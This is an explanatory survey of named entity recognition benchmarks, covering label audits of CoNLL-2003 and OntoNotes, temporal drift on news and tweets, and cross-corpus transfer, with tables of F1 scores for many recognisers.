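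The economic tables are hard to label partly because they are full of abbreviations, such as NYMEX and CEFTA, some of which are organisations and some MISC. They also contain obscure names, such as a ship called Algoa Day, without a surrounding sentence to give context. In one report, "Manitoba" is short for a company, Manitoba Pork, but all three models labelled it as the province. The tables also capitalise things that are not names, like "Wheat" and "Maize (Flint)", which led the models to label them as names.

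For a company that wants to process invoices or price lists, the row with scores around 80 is more relevant than the overall 97. Much of the data behind the overall score is sports results, which repeat a simple pattern of team, number, team, number.

### OntoNotes

Far less work has gone into auditing OntoNotes. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala knew of no earlier audit of its English name labels, and theirs still appears to be the only one. They read every mention of four rare types (languages, laws, events and products), and searched lists of mentions for words that were new, or unusual for a name or for its type. They also reviewed the most frequent pairings of a name with a type, which is how they found the "first" of "for the first time" labelled as a person. They did not use cross-checking.

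An audit of OntoNotes 5.0 corrected the boundaries or type of nearly 8% of mentions and changed about 10% of sentences. In the test set, 820 corrections changed only the boundaries and 53 changed only the type, whereas wrong types were the most common error in CoNLL-2003. Under the guidelines, "White House" should be marked without "the", but the annotators often included it. The guidelines are unclear about possessives, and the annotations leave out the ending in "Yasser Arafat" but include it in "Boris Yeltsin's".

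Strict F1 penalises each of these boundary errors more than a missed name, but few users care whether a recogniser returns "the White House" or "White House". Some of the errors that lower OntoNotes scores are therefore harmless in practice.

A more serious fault is that the labels are misaligned with the words in at least four or five stretches of the training data, mainly in telephone transcripts. One stretch runs for more than 5,000 lines. Models trained on this data learn from labels that belong to other words, which may have contributed to the low scores on telephone calls.

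Three NER libraries scored 1.0 to 1.6 points higher overall after retraining on the corrected data. Scores for works of art rose by 11 to 18 points, while scores for sums of money fell by 2 to 4. Bernier-Colborne and Vajjala did not search for names that the original annotators had overlooked, though they added some they happened to notice, including "Putin" and "Iraq". The true error rate is therefore probably higher than 8%, which makes the noise ceiling on OntoNotes harder to estimate. The corpus licence prevents them from publishing the corrected text, so licensed researchers have to ask for the labels, and most published scores still use the old ones.

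### Better labels on the same text

Every audit leaves the documents unchanged, apart from repairs to word and sentence breaks. A score of 97 on CleanCoNLL is more trustworthy than 94 on the original, but it still measures accuracy only on Reuters stories from December 1996, so it can't show how accurate the same recogniser would be on other text.

Two incidental findings from the audits suggest that the difference could be large. On CoNLL#, the recogniser LUKE found 99.2% of seen mentions, those whose exact form and type occur in the training data, but 94.6% of unseen ones. Correcting the labels had raised both figures but left most of the gap. Reiss and colleagues also found that their simple models scored roughly 5 points higher when tested on a random tenth of the shuffled corpus than when trained on August stories and tested on December ones. They attributed this to the dates, because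 a shuffled training set includes December stories. If a few months within one news agency's output can lower scores that much, the effect of moving to a later decade needs its own test.

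## Tests on newer news text

Liu and Ritter (2023), in *Do CoNLL-2003 Named Entity Taggers Still Work Well in 2023?*, rebuilt the CoNLL-2003 test from newer text to find out whether recognisers' scores hold up over time. They labelled Reuters articles from December 2020 by the same rules and ran more than 20 recognisers on them, all trained on the original stories from August 1996. The best recognisers scored as well on the new text as on the old. This is the strongest evidence that progress on the benchmark is real, although some older designs lost up to a fifth of their F1.

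### A second test set from the same source

Almost all the articles in the original test set date from 5 to 7 December 1996. Liu and Ritter collected Reuters articles from the same three days of 2020 from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They split the text into tokens with the software used in 2003 and picked articles at random until they had 46,587 tokens, close to the original's 46,435.

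The two researchers did the labelling themselves. One labelled 96% of the articles and the other labelled half. Many articles therefore have two sets of labels. They mixed in articles from the old test set to check that they were following the old rules. Their labels for these articles scored an F1 of 95.46 against the original labels, which is close, given how many of the original labels are wrong. On the new articles, the second annotator's labels scored an F1 of 96.23 against the first's, which served as the gold labels. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.974 per token.

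The 2020-news test set has a different mix of articles from the old one. Liu and Ritter counted 71 documents in the old set that list sports results, and these contain 2,577 of its 5,648 mentions. The new set has far less of this material, so it has only 4,007 mentions in the same amount of text, and its sentences are almost twice as long on average. Names in sports tables are easy to recognise, so having fewer of them could have made the new test harder. To check, the researchers removed the tables from the old set, and they report that the results did not change.

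### Which recognisers kept their scores

Liu and Ritter fine-tuned most of the models themselves on the original training set, used the development set to choose settings, and averaged five runs with different random starting points. None of the models had learned from text as recent as December 2020, so none could have read the test articles in advance. The last column of the table gives the change as a percentage of the old score:

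$$\Delta F_1 = 100 \times \frac{F_1^{\text{2020}} - F_1^{\text{1996}}}{F_1^{\text{1996}}}$$

| Recogniser | F1, 1996 text | F1, 2020 text | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM-CRF | 91.00 | 72.57 | −20.3% |
| BiLSTM-CNN | 89.02 | 75.59 | −15.1% |
| Stanford recogniser | 88.28 | 76.58 | −13.3% |
| BiLSTM-CNN-CRF | 90.25 | 84.37 | −6.5% |
| ELMo | 92.36 | 87.08 | −5.7% |
| Flair | 92.46 | 87.31 | −5.6% |
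| Pooled Flair | 93.15 | 88.82 | −4.6% |
| BERT-large | 91.77 | 89.93 | −2.0% |
| T5-large | 91.93 | 91.39 | −0.6% |
| RoBERTa-large | 92.71 | 93.30 | +0.6% |
| LUKE | 94.25 | 95.29 | +1.1% |

The three BiLSTM recognisers use GloVe, which gives each word the same vector in every context, and feed these vectors into a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time. ELMo and Flair also use recurrent networks, but their vectors depend on the rest of the sentence. BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and LUKE are transformers, a newer type of network that relates all the words of a sentence to each other at once. RoBERTa has the same basic design as BERT but was trained on much more text, and LUKE extends RoBERTa with special treatment of names.

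Scores on the old test set were a poor guide to these differences. Pooled Flair scored 0.4 points higher than RoBERTa-large on the 1996 articles but 4.5 points lower on the 2020 ones, so anyone choosing between them by published score would have picked the worse recogniser for current news.

The 20% loss is probably not typical of BiLSTM recognisers. Liu and Ritter took their three from different public code repositories, and although the designs are very similar, the losses range from 6.5% to 20.3%. Carlson, Bauer and Manning (2025), in *A New Pair of GloVes*, trained another recurrent tagger with GloVe vectors on the same 1996 stories. With four sizes of the older GloVe vectors, it lost between 7% and 9% on the 2020 articles, so details of the code seem to explain much of the larger losses.

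Larger models mostly kept their scores better. The smallest version of T5, with 60 million parameters, lost 2.9%, while the version with 3 billion gained 0.7%. BERT-base lost 4.0%, twice as much as BERT-large. RoBERTa was an exception, since its base version gained 1.1%, more than its large version. Size also doesn't explain why RoBERTa-base did so much better than BERT-base, which is only slightly smaller.

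The amount of labelled training text greatly affected how well Flair carried over to newer text, but it made little difference for RoBERTa. With a tenth of the training set, Flair scored 86.90 on the old test set and 79.11 on the new one, a loss of 9.0%. RoBERTa-base, trained on the same tenth, scored 88.28 and 88.49. Presumably RoBERTa had already learned a lot about names in pretraining, while Flair relied more on the labelled examples.

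Wrong labels lower scores on the old test set, so a gain on the newer text does not mean that these recognisers have become better at 2020 news than at 1996 news. LUKE scores 97.1 on the corrected CoNLL# and 95.3 on the 2020 articles, so against clean labels it may have lost a point or two. The 2020 labels aren't perfect either, and LUKE's score on them is less than a point below the agreement between the two annotators, so this test can't show whether such a small difference is real.

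### Overfitting to the test set

Liu and Ritter considered two explanations for the losses. The first is overfitting through test reuse. Since 2003, researchers have tried many designs on the same 231 articles and published the ones that scored well. Some of those designs may have scored well because they happened to suit those articles, and that advantage would disappear on new ones. The second explanation is temporal drift, the loss of accuracy as the test text gets further in time from the model's training text.

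Liu and Ritter plotted each model's score on the new text against its score on the old test set and fitted a straight line. The slope was 2.73, so a recogniser that scored one point higher than another on the old articles scored on average about 2.7 points higher on the new ones. If overfitting were widespread, the slope should have been below 1, because part of each gain on the old test set would not have carried over to new text. If anything, the benchmark scores had understated progress. The slope is only an average, though, and individual models such as Pooled Flair fall well below the line.

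To test each model individually, they also pooled the whole 1996 corpus and drew new training, development and test sets from it, with the same numbers of articles as before. A model whose score depended on the particular articles in the original test set should do worse on a different selection. Of 17 models, 15 scored higher, by 0.4% to 3.0%. SciBERT fell by 0.1%. XLM-RoBERTa fell by 1.5%, but its five runs varied so widely that at least one must have gone badly wrong.

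This second test could have missed a small loss from overfitting. Liu and Ritter made only one new split, for lack of computing power, and they acknowledge that it may have been an easy one. Reiss and colleagues had already found that shuffling the August and December stories together raised scores, and a similar rise here could have hidden the loss.

An easier new split could hardly mask a large overfitting effect. Flair lost 5.6% on the 2020 articles but gained 0.8% on the new split. If overfitting explained the whole loss, the new split would have to be more than 6% easier for Flair. It is probably not that much easier, because four RoBERTa-based models gained only 0.4% to 2.4% on it. Those models lost nothing on the 2020 articles, so they show no sign of overfitting. Overfitting is therefore unlikely to be the main cause of the losses.

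### Newer pretraining text

Every recogniser in the study learned from labels on the same 1996 stories, so the age of the labels can't explain why some scores fell more than others. Their pretraining text, however, varied in age. ELMo and Flair had been pretrained mostly on news from 2007 to 2011. Liu and Ritter pretrained both again from scratch on a billion tokens of news from 2016 to 2019, then fine-tuned them on the 1996 labels.

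| Recogniser | Pretraining news | F1, 1996 text | F1, 2020 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 2007–2011 | 92.36 | 87.08 |
| ELMo | 2016–2019 | 92.11 | 90.79 |
| Flair | 2007–2011 | 92.46 | 87.31 |
| Flair | 2016–2019 | 90.91 | 88.46 |
| Pooled Flair | 2007–2011 | 93.15 | 88.82 |
| Pooled Flair | 2016–2019 | 92.98 | 89.73 |

Without any new labels, ELMo gained 3.7 points on the 2020 articles, closing more than half of its gap with RoBERTa-large. Flair's result is less impressive. Its relative loss fell from 5.6% to 2.7%, but more than half of that improvement comes from a lower score on the old articles. The two news collections may also differ in ways other than date, such as which websites they cover.

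Training a transformer from scratch was too expensive, so the researchers continued pretraining the existing RoBERTa base model. They made thirteen versions, each with additional news from one year between 2007 and 2019, and fine-tuned them all on the 1996 labels. The correlation between the year and the relative change in F1 was 0.55. With only thirteen points, that is borderline statistically significant, and without 2019 it falls to about 0.32. All thirteen versions scored higher on the new articles than on the old ones, and their scores on the new articles ranged only from 92.7 to 93.3. The experiment could not have shown a large effect, because the original RoBERTa had already been trained on news up to February 2019.

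Liu and Ritter conclude that drift is the main reason why some recognisers kept their scores better than others. The ELMo result supports this, but the rest of their evidence points equally to the model's design and the amount and kind of text it was trained on. SciBERT, for example, was trained on scientific papers published as late as 2019 and still lost 8.9%, so recent text doesn't help much if it is the wrong kind.

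Carlson and colleagues also reported mixed results in 2025, when they compared the GloVe vectors of 2014 with a new set made in 2024, using the same tagger and the 1996 labels. On the 2020 articles, the new vectors scored 2.1 points higher than the old ones at the smallest size and 0.9 lower at the next, and the scores differed by less than 0.2 at the two largest. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of age, because about three quarters of the text used to make the 2024 vectors is news from 1994 to 2010. Another new set, made from a far larger and more recent web collection, had the best score on the 2020 articles, 85.1.

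Some of the improvements were clearly due to newer vocabulary. The 2014 vectors have no entry for "covid", and the tagger that used them left COVID-19 unlabelled, while the tagger with the newer vectors marked it as MISC. Carlson and colleagues also trained and tested their tagger on news published in 47 countries in 2023. On this news, the new vectors scored 0.3 to 2.5 points higher in all four sizes. The tagger with the old vectors mislabelled "Bolsonaro" as a place.

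### Drift on Twitter

Most research on drift in NER has used tweets, because the people and events they mention change quickly and every tweet has a date. Derczynski and Augenstein (2015), in *USFD*, tried to compensate for drift in a Twitter recogniser. Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro (2020), in *Temporally-Informed Analysis of Named Entity Recognition*, labelled persons, organisations and locations in 12,000 tweets, 2,000 from each year from 2014 to 2019. They trained a separate recogniser on each of the first five years and tested all five on tweets from 2019.

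Recognisers trained on more recent tweets generally did better, partly because those tweets contained more of the names in the test. The effect was largest for organisations, where a GloVe-based model had an F1 of 41.6 after training on 2014 tweets and 56.3 after training on 2018 tweets. With Flair vectors, the scores were 53.8 and 61.8. Recall on unseen mentions also rose, from 53.7% to 64.4% with GloVe, so the recognisers must also have learned something useful from the surrounding words.

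Agarwal and Nenkova (2021) objected in *Temporal Effects on Pre-trained Models for Language Processing Tasks* that testing on a single year shows only that newer training labels are better for that year, not whether a recogniser gets worse with time. They used the same tweets but tested each recogniser on every later year. The table gives the F1 of two recognisers trained on tweets from 2014.

| Test year | GloVe | RoBERTa |
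|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 55.2 | 67.5 |
| 2016 | 56.2 | 69.4 |
| 2017 | 55.1 | 68.3 |
| 2018 | 51.1 | 67.8 |
| 2019 | 54.1 | 77.8 |

Neither recogniser declines steadily, and Agarwal and Nenkova found no statistically significant decline for either across all the training years. RoBERTa did much better in 2019. Agarwal and Nenkova warn that the later years are hard to compare with the earlier ones because tweets became longer after Twitter raised its character limit in late 2017. Longer tweets can't fully explain RoBERTa's gain, because the 2018 tweets were longer too and RoBERTa gained nothing on them. Label quality may have played a part, since Rijhwani and Preoţiuc-Pietro had checked labels by hand to keep errors out of their test data.

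A recogniser without pretraining, however, did worse on newer tweets. It started with random word vectors and was trained only on the 2014 tweets, and its F1 fell from 21.8 on the 2015 tweets to 10.1 on those from 2019. Pretraining on unlabelled text thus seems to prevent most of the decline over time, which fits the results on Reuters news. But Agarwal and Nenkova doubt that the date of the pretraining text matters much. Recognisers using GloVe and ELMo showed no significant decline, although both were pretrained only on text older than most or all of the tweets.

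This conflicts with Liu and Ritter's explanation, though the two studies cover different lengths of time. The latest tweets date from about five years after the GloVe vectors were released, while the 2020 articles were written at least nine years after the news that ELMo and Flair were first trained on. A slow effect could therefore be clear in the articles but too small to see in the tweets.

Newer labels raised scores even where there was no decline. On the 2019 tweets, the GloVe-based recogniser scored 54.1 after training on 2014 labels and 63.0 after training on 2018 labels. RoBERTa gained much less, going from 77.8 to 80.0. Choosing a better pretrained model therefore improved scores far more than relabelling did. RoBERTa trained on 2014 labels scored almost 15 points higher than the GloVe-based recogniser trained on 2018 labels.

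Labelling is expensive, so researchers have looked for cheaper ways to keep a recogniser current. Chen, Neves and Solorio (2021), in *Mitigating Temporal-Drift*, selected tweets on trending topics for retraining, so that people needed to label fewer. Agarwal and Nenkova used a recogniser trained on old tweets to label new ones, then trained another on the old human labels and the new automatic ones. This worked better than training on new human labels alone, but not better than training on old and new human labels together. *A Study of Temporal Fusion Strategies for Named Entity Recognition* (2026) instead gave the model each document's year in experiments on historical texts.

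Ushio, Neves and colleagues (2022) found in *Named Entity Recognition in Twitter* that self-labelling did not help. Their dataset contains 11,382 tweets from September 2019 to August 2021, labelled with seven entity types. They trained recognisers on the first year and tested them on the second. To measure drift, they retrained the recognisers on the same number of tweets drawn from both years. Six of the nine models improved and three got worse, with changes between −1.0 and +1.8 points. Among three models pretrained on tweets up to 2019, 2020 and 2021, the 2021 model did no better than the 2019 model.

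### The same kind of text

In Ushio and colleagues' experiment, RoBERTa-large scored 64.8 on the second year's tweets and 66.3 once its training data included tweets from that year, so a year of drift lowered its score by about 1.5 points. The same model scores around 93 on Reuters news from either 1996 or 2020. Most of the gap between the tweet and news scores is unrelated to the date of the text, and part of it comes from the different list of entity types.

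Liu and Ritter's test set can't measure this kind of loss, because they kept the news agency, the edited style and the four entity types the same to isolate the effect of time. Their result can reassure a company that runs a good transformer-based recogniser on current news that training labels from 1996 are not, by themselves, a serious problem. It doesn't extend to contracts or chat logs, whatever their date, and Liu and Ritter caution that a recogniser in real use may meet types of text that did not exist when its training data were collected.

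## Training on one corpus and testing on another

In a cross-corpus experiment, researchers train a recogniser on one labelled corpus and test it on another, which may differ in its type of source, decade and annotators. Liu and Ritter, by contrast, changed the date of the news and kept nearly everything else the same. A company does much the same as a cross-corpus experiment when it downloads a recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003 and runs it on its own email. Scores usually fall, sometimes by more than half, but part of the fall would have happened with any training data.

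### Two baselines

Suppose a recogniser scores 90 on test text from its own corpus and 40 on a second corpus. Some of that 50-point drop may be because the second corpus is harder. If another recogniser, trained on labelled text from the second corpus, scores only 60 there, then 30 of the 50 points would have been lost even with the right training data.

Write $F_{A \to B}$ for the F1 of a recogniser trained on corpus $A$ and tested on corpus $B$. The drop then splits into two parts:

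$$F_{A \to A} - F_{A \to B} = \underbrace{(F_{A \to A} - F_{B \to B})}_{\text{harder test}} + \underbrace{(F_{B \to B} - F_{A \to B})}_{\text{transfer loss}}$$

The transfer loss is the part that labelled examples of the target text could recover. The other part covers everything that makes it harder to score well on $B$, including messy text, unreliable gold labels and a small training set. It can be negative if $B$ is the easier corpus.

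### Seven corpora and three older systems

Augenstein, Derczynski and Bontcheva (2017), in *Generalisation in Named Entity Recognition*, ran a large early experiment of this kind. Their seven corpora were CoNLL-2003, OntoNotes, the older MUC 7 and ACE collections, and three sets of tweets. To make the labels comparable, they kept only persons, locations and organisations. They tested the Stanford recogniser, a plainer statistical tagger called CRFSuite, and SENNA, an early neural network that used word vectors. All three are older than BERT, so the scores are out of date, but few later studies cover as many kinds of text.

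They first trained and tested each system on each corpus separately, counting every genre in OntoNotes and ACE as its own corpus. Then they took the systems trained on OntoNotes newswire, their largest set of labelled news, and tested them on all the other corpora. These are some of the results for the Stanford recogniser.

| Test text | F1, trained on the same corpus | F1, trained on OntoNotes newswire |
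|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 test set | 87.1 | 53.5 |
| MUC 7 newswire | 60.1 | 61.3 |
| OntoNotes broadcast conversation | 72.5 | 69.4 |
| OntoNotes web text | 60.5 | 62.2 |
| OntoNotes telephone calls | 54.1 | 62.5 |
| OntoNotes broadcast news | 85.8 | 47.9 |
| OntoNotes magazines | 80.7 | 45.6 |
| MSM 2013 tweets | 70.3 | 38.9 |
| UMBC tweets | 23.9 | 37.6 |

Over all 18 test sets, the average score fell from about 58 to about 44. The recogniser lost 34 points on CoNLL-2003, even though that corpus is newswire like the training text, and gained 8 on telephone calls.

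Training set size explains the telephone result. OntoNotes has only 856 labelled mentions of these three types for training on calls, against 33,676 for newswire, and the same project labelled both. Training on a large set from another genre worked better than training on a tiny set of calls. The same happened with the UMBC tweets, which have 321 training mentions.

Augenstein and colleagues also tested the effect of training-set size by cutting every training set down to those 321 mentions. The Stanford recogniser's score on OntoNotes newswire fell from 82.8 to 41.3 when it was trained on the smaller newswire set. Its score on the Ritter corpus, another set of tweets, fell from 48.6 to 42.7, so with equal amounts of training text it no longer did better on news than on those tweets. Much of the apparent difficulty of tweets therefore came from a shortage of labelled examples, although the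 UMBC tweets remained hard at any training-set size.

The losses on broadcast news and magazines are harder to explain. The same project labelled these texts too, and the paper gives no specific reason for the steep drop. Later taggers trained on CoNLL-2003 scored above 86 on OntoNotes broadcast news, so its language can't be that different from newswire. A quirk in the data or the set-up may have lowered these two scores, which also pull down the average. ACE's broadcast news lowers the average too, because the Stanford recogniser scored zero on its uncapitalised names.

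For comparison, the researchers built a simple memorisation baseline. It works like the lookup baseline of the 2003 competition, except that a name with several labels in the training text keeps its most frequent one. They found that it predicted the scores of the real systems, both within and across corpora, and they recommend it as a quick way to choose training data. This works fairly well in their own figures. When the training data was switched to OntoNotes newswire, the Stanford recogniser's score fell on all nine test sets where the baseline's score fell, and rose on six of the other nine, where the baseline's score rose.

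The CoNLL-2003 results show the limits of the method. The lookup scored 32.3 on the test set with names from CoNLL's own training text and 32.1 with names from OntoNotes newswire, but the Stanford recogniser still lost 34 points.

### Names that occur in both training and test text

Every lookup depends on overlap, which is how often test names also occur in the training text. Taillé, Guigue and Gallinari (2020), in *Contextualized Embeddings in Named-Entity Recognition*, measured overlap by sorting test mentions into three groups. An exact match has the same form and type as a mention in the training text. A partial match shares at least one significant word with a training mention of the same type, as the name of another Clinton might. All other mentions are new.

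Besides the two standard corpora, Carlson and colleagues used WNUT-17, which Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues built for a competition on unusual and previously unseen names. It has six entity types, and Carlson and colleagues describe its text as user posts from sites such as YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. No name in the test set exactly matches one in the training set. *Results of the WNUT2017 Shared Task on Novel and Emerging Entity Recognition* (Derczynski, Nichols and colleagues, 2017) gives the example "kktny in 30 mins?!", in which even human experts struggle to spot "kktny" as a name and work out what it refers to.

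For a fair comparison, Taillé and colleagues converted the OntoNotes and WNUT-17 types to CoNLL's where they could and dropped the rest, including dates and numbers. The table uses these reduced versions.

| Training text | Test text | Exact match | Partial match | New |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | CoNLL-2003 | 52% | 20% | 28% |
| OntoNotes | OntoNotes | 69% | 20% | 11% |
| CoNLL-2003 | OntoNotes | 42% | 28% | 30% |
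| WNUT-17 | WNUT-17 | 0% | 12% | 88% |
| CoNLL-2003 | WNUT-17 | 7% | 14% | 78% |

More than half of the mentions in the CoNLL-2003 test set, and more than two thirds in OntoNotes, are exact repeats of names in the training data. The share varies widely by entity type. In CoNLL-2003 it is 82% for locations but only 14% for persons, because news stories often mention the same countries but different people.

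Taillé and colleagues call this much overlap unrealistic because a recogniser in use has to process far more text than anyone labelled for it. That reasoning fits an archive or a news monitor, but it applies less to an accounts department that receives invoices from the same forty suppliers every month. Overlap there could well be higher than in either benchmark.

Overlap figures from different papers often can't be compared. *What Do Biomedical NER and Entity Linking Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) reports a 6.6% overlap between the training and test names of JNLPBA, a corpus of biology abstracts. This is a Jaccard overlap, the number of distinct names found in both sets divided by the number found in either. It counts a repeated name once, whereas Taillé's percentages count every occurrence. The 2026 paper also reports that in CellLink, a corpus of cell types, the overlap is 9.1% for the names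 as written and 40.6% for the concepts they refer to, so a test name can be new to a recogniser even when its concept appeared in training.

### From Reuters news to OntoNotes and WNUT-17

Taillé and colleagues trained taggers on CoNLL-2003 and tested them on the two reduced corpora. The taggers shared the same small recurrent network and differed only in the word vectors fed into it, which came from BERT, from ELMo, or from GloVe combined with a component that learns from a word's letters. The researchers did not fine-tune BERT, so its score of 90.5 on CoNLL-2003 is a little below what the model usually reaches. They also trained each tagger on the target corpora to provide the second baseline. All scores are averages of five runs.

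| Vectors | Tested on | CoNLL-2003 score | Score on the target | Score with target training | Harder test | Transfer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | OntoNotes | 90.5 | 85.0 | 93.5 | −3.0 | 8.5 |
| ELMo | OntoNotes | 91.8 | 83.4 | 93.4 | −1.6 | 10.0 |
| GloVe + letters | OntoNotes | 89.9 | 77.9 | 91.0 | −1.1 | 13.1 |
| BERT | WNUT-17 | 90.5 | 37.6 | 57.0 | 33.5 | 19.4 |
| ELMo | WNUT-17 | 91.8 | 41.0 | 52.1 | 39.7 | 11.1 |
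| GloVe + letters | WNUT-17 | 89.9 | 27.2 | 38.0 | 51.9 | 10.8 |

With BERT vectors, the tagger scored 52.9 points lower on WNUT-17 than on Reuters news. Training on WNUT-17 would have recovered 19.4 of those points. The other 33.5, nearly two thirds of the drop, can't be explained by training on a different corpus.

For OntoNotes, by contrast, the 5.5-point drop understates the loss from transfer. The Reuters-trained tagger scored 8.5 points below one trained on OntoNotes. The drop was smaller than that because OntoNotes, reduced to CoNLL's types, is an easier corpus for a tagger trained on it.

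The split is rough, mainly because the training sets differ so much in size. CoNLL-2003 has about 14,000 training sentences, WNUT-17 about 1,000 and OntoNotes nearly 60,000. With more labelled posts, the WNUT-trained tagger would presumably score higher than 57.0, which would move points from the "harder test" column to the transfer loss, so the transfer loss of 19.4 is best read as a minimum. The 8.5 points for OntoNotes may be too high, since some of them may reflect four times as much training text rather than the source of that text. Converting the entity types also adds errors, which a later section covers.

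In the same table, the tagger with ELMo vectors scored 41.0 on WNUT-17 after training on Reuters news from 1996, while the tagger with GloVe vectors scored 38.0 after training on WNUT-17's own posts. Better pretraining helped more than labelled examples from the target corpus, at least when there were only a thousand of them.

The OntoNotes scores also differ by genre.

| Genre of OntoNotes | BERT | GloVe + letters |
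|---|---|---|
| Broadcast news | 88.4 | 86.3 |
| Broadcast conversation | 87.2 | 80.4 |
| Newswire | 84.7 | 77.0 |
| Telephone | 84.5 | 79.7 |
| Magazines | 82.4 | 70.7 |
| Web | 79.5 | 69.2 |

Chiu and Nichols' network, which was trained on OntoNotes and had to find all eighteen entity types, did worst on telephone calls. Here a tagger trained on Reuters stories does as well on calls as on newswire, and the GloVe version does better on calls. One likely reason is the mix of entity types. By Augenstein and colleagues' counts, organisations make up 43% of the persons, places and organisations in OntoNotes newswire, but only 8% in the calls, which include chat about relatives and home towns. Organisations were the hardest of the three types in their tests, and only 18% of those in the OntoNotes test set exactly match names in the CoNLL-2003 training text.

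### Do memorised names explain the drop?

A popular explanation for poor transfer is that recognisers memorise names and new text contains fewer of the names they know. The figures support the first claim better than the second. These are the F1 scores for each group of mentions from the BERT-based tagger trained on CoNLL-2003.

| Tested on | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
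| CoNLL-2003 | 95.7 | 88.8 | 82.2 | 90.5 |
| OntoNotes | 95.1 | 82.9 | 73.5 | 85.0 |
| WNUT-17 | 57.4 | 56.3 | 32.4 | 37.6 |

New names are clearly harder everywhere. But suppose the tagger had kept its CoNLL-2003 scores of 95.7, 88.8 and 82.2, and only the proportions of the three groups had changed. Weighting those scores by the mix of names in WNUT-17 gives an overall F1 of about 84. The shortage of familiar names would then explain some 6 of the 53 points lost. For OntoNotes the same sum gives 89.7, which explains less than 1 point of 5.5. (F1 scores don't strictly average like this, but weighting each row of the table by its own mix reproduces the overall score to within 0.2 points.)

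Nearly all the loss therefore occurs within the groups. On WNUT-17, scores fall by 50 points on new names and by 38 even on exact matches, though there are few of those. The tagger seems to lose the help of the surrounding words. In a Reuters story, an unknown name followed by "said on Tuesday" is easy to recognise as a person. Posts have fewer such cues, and the cues are different. Memorisation still matters, because a tagger that can't use the context has little else to rely on. The gap between exact matches and new names widens from 13.5 points on CoNLL-2003 to 21.6 on OntoNotes and 25.0 on WNUT-17.

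Augenstein and colleagues' results fit the memorisation explanation even less well. They count a name as seen if its form occurs in the training text, whatever its type. When the Stanford recogniser trained on CoNLL-2003, it scored 95.1 on seen names in the test set and 82.7 on unseen ones. When it trained on OntoNotes newswire, it scored 54.3 on seen names and 62.5 on unseen ones. Averaged over the three systems, scores were also higher for unseen names on the CoNLL development set and on two of the three sets of tweets, though by less than a point on one of those. Across all the test sets, the systems still scored higher on seen names on average, 56.1 to 47.7, but the gap was much smaller than when they trained and tested on the same corpus.

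The researchers suspect that CoNLL's many cricket reports are so regular that a system can guess unfamiliar names from their position. Conflicting labels could be another cause. A recogniser trained on hundreds of examples of "Milan" as a city will label it a location in a football report, where the CoNLL annotators labelled it an organisation. Names absent from the training data don't create this bias. *Padārtha* (2026), a study of Sanskrit texts, isolates this effect in 1,227 mentions whose correct type is not the usual one for that word. Fine-tuned models gave a wrong type in 27% to 33% of these cases, at least as often as they gave the right one.

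Pretraining on unlabelled text helps taggers considerably with names they have not seen before, which suggests that transfer does not depend mainly on memorised names. This table shows how many points BERT vectors add over GloVe vectors combined with character-level features, for taggers trained on CoNLL-2003.

| Tested on | Exact match | Partial match | New | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL-2003 | +0.4 | +3.3 | −0.9 | +0.6 |
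| OntoNotes | +1.2 | +9.0 | +13.1 | +7.1 |
| WNUT-17 | +1.5 | +9.5 | +12.8 | +10.4 |

BERT and the model it is compared with score about the same on the CoNLL-2003 test set. On other text, BERT scores 7 to 10 points higher, with most of the gain on names that don't appear in the training data. Most of the benefit of pretraining therefore doesn't show up in CoNLL-2003 test scores.

BERT and GloVe differ in many ways, so this comparison doesn't show which difference is responsible. Taillé and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with ELMo, whose bottom layer represents each word from its letters alone. Using the full model instead of that layer raised F1 on new names by 2.3 points on CoNLL-2003, 6.3 on OntoNotes and 3.9 on WNUT-17, so context from pretraining helps more on the other two corpora. But on WNUT-17 the bottom layer alone scored 37.6 overall, the same as BERT, so a good part of the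 improvement on social media must come from handling odd spellings. GloVe has no vector for about 20% of the words in WNUT-17's test names, compared with 5% in CoNLL-2003.

### Finding names and choosing their types

Strict F1 doesn't distinguish names a recogniser missed from names it gave the wrong type. In their paper on *T-NER*, a software library for training and comparing recognisers, Ushio and Camacho-Collados (2022) fine-tuned a large multilingual encoder, XLM-R, on each of seven English corpora and tested each version on all seven. They ignored types and counted a mention as correct if its boundaries were right.

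| Trained on | OntoNotes | CoNLL-2003 | WNUT-17 | Wikipedia | Finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OntoNotes | 91.6 | 65.4 | 53.6 | 47.5 | 18.3 |
| CoNLL-2003 | 62.2 | 96.0 | 69.1 | 61.7 | 22.7 |
| WNUT-17 | 41.8 | 85.7 | 68.3 | 54.5 | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia | 32.8 | 73.3 | 53.6 | 93.4 | 12.2 |
| Finance | 48.2 | 73.2 | 60.9 | 58.9 | 82.0 |
| All seven corpora | 90.9 | 93.8 | 60.9 | 91.3 | 75.5 |

The other two corpora are biomedical and label things like proteins and chemicals. All 22 transfers into or out of them scored 0.0. Low scores are unsurprising, since a model trained to find people's names doesn't learn to mark enzymes, but an exact zero in every pair is odd because one would expect at least one chance match.

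When entity types are ignored, the encoder trained on Reuters news scored slightly higher on WNUT-17 than the one trained on WNUT-17 itself, 69.1 to 68.3. With a smaller version of XLM-R, its lead was 3.6 points. By this measure there is no transfer loss from CoNLL-2003 to WNUT-17, whereas Taillé's tagger with BERT vectors lost 19.4 points. The two experiments differ in both model and data preparation, so we can't attribute the whole difference to ignoring types. Still, types are plainly a large part of the difficulty, since the encoder trained on WNUT-17 falls from 68.3 to 58.5 on its own test set when it must also get the type right.

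So someone who only wants to black out every name in a set of forum posts could do reasonably well with a recogniser trained on news. The finance column shows that this doesn't hold for every kind of document. Training on any of the other four corpora in the table gives a score of no more than 23 there, compared with 82.0 for training on the financial text itself. The exact figure is uncertain, because the test has only 303 sentences and the smaller XLM-R scored 33.5 where the larger one scored 22.7, but either score would be too low to be useful in practice.

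OntoNotes and CoNLL-2003 also transfer badly to each other in this table, at 62.2 and 65.4, even though both are largely news. Taillé's tagger scored 85.0 from CoNLL-2003 to OntoNotes, with a weaker encoder and with entity types counted. The main difference is that Ushio and Camacho-Collados left in dates, sums of money and numbers, which only OntoNotes labels, so their low scores mostly reflect the two corpora's different rules for what counts as a name.

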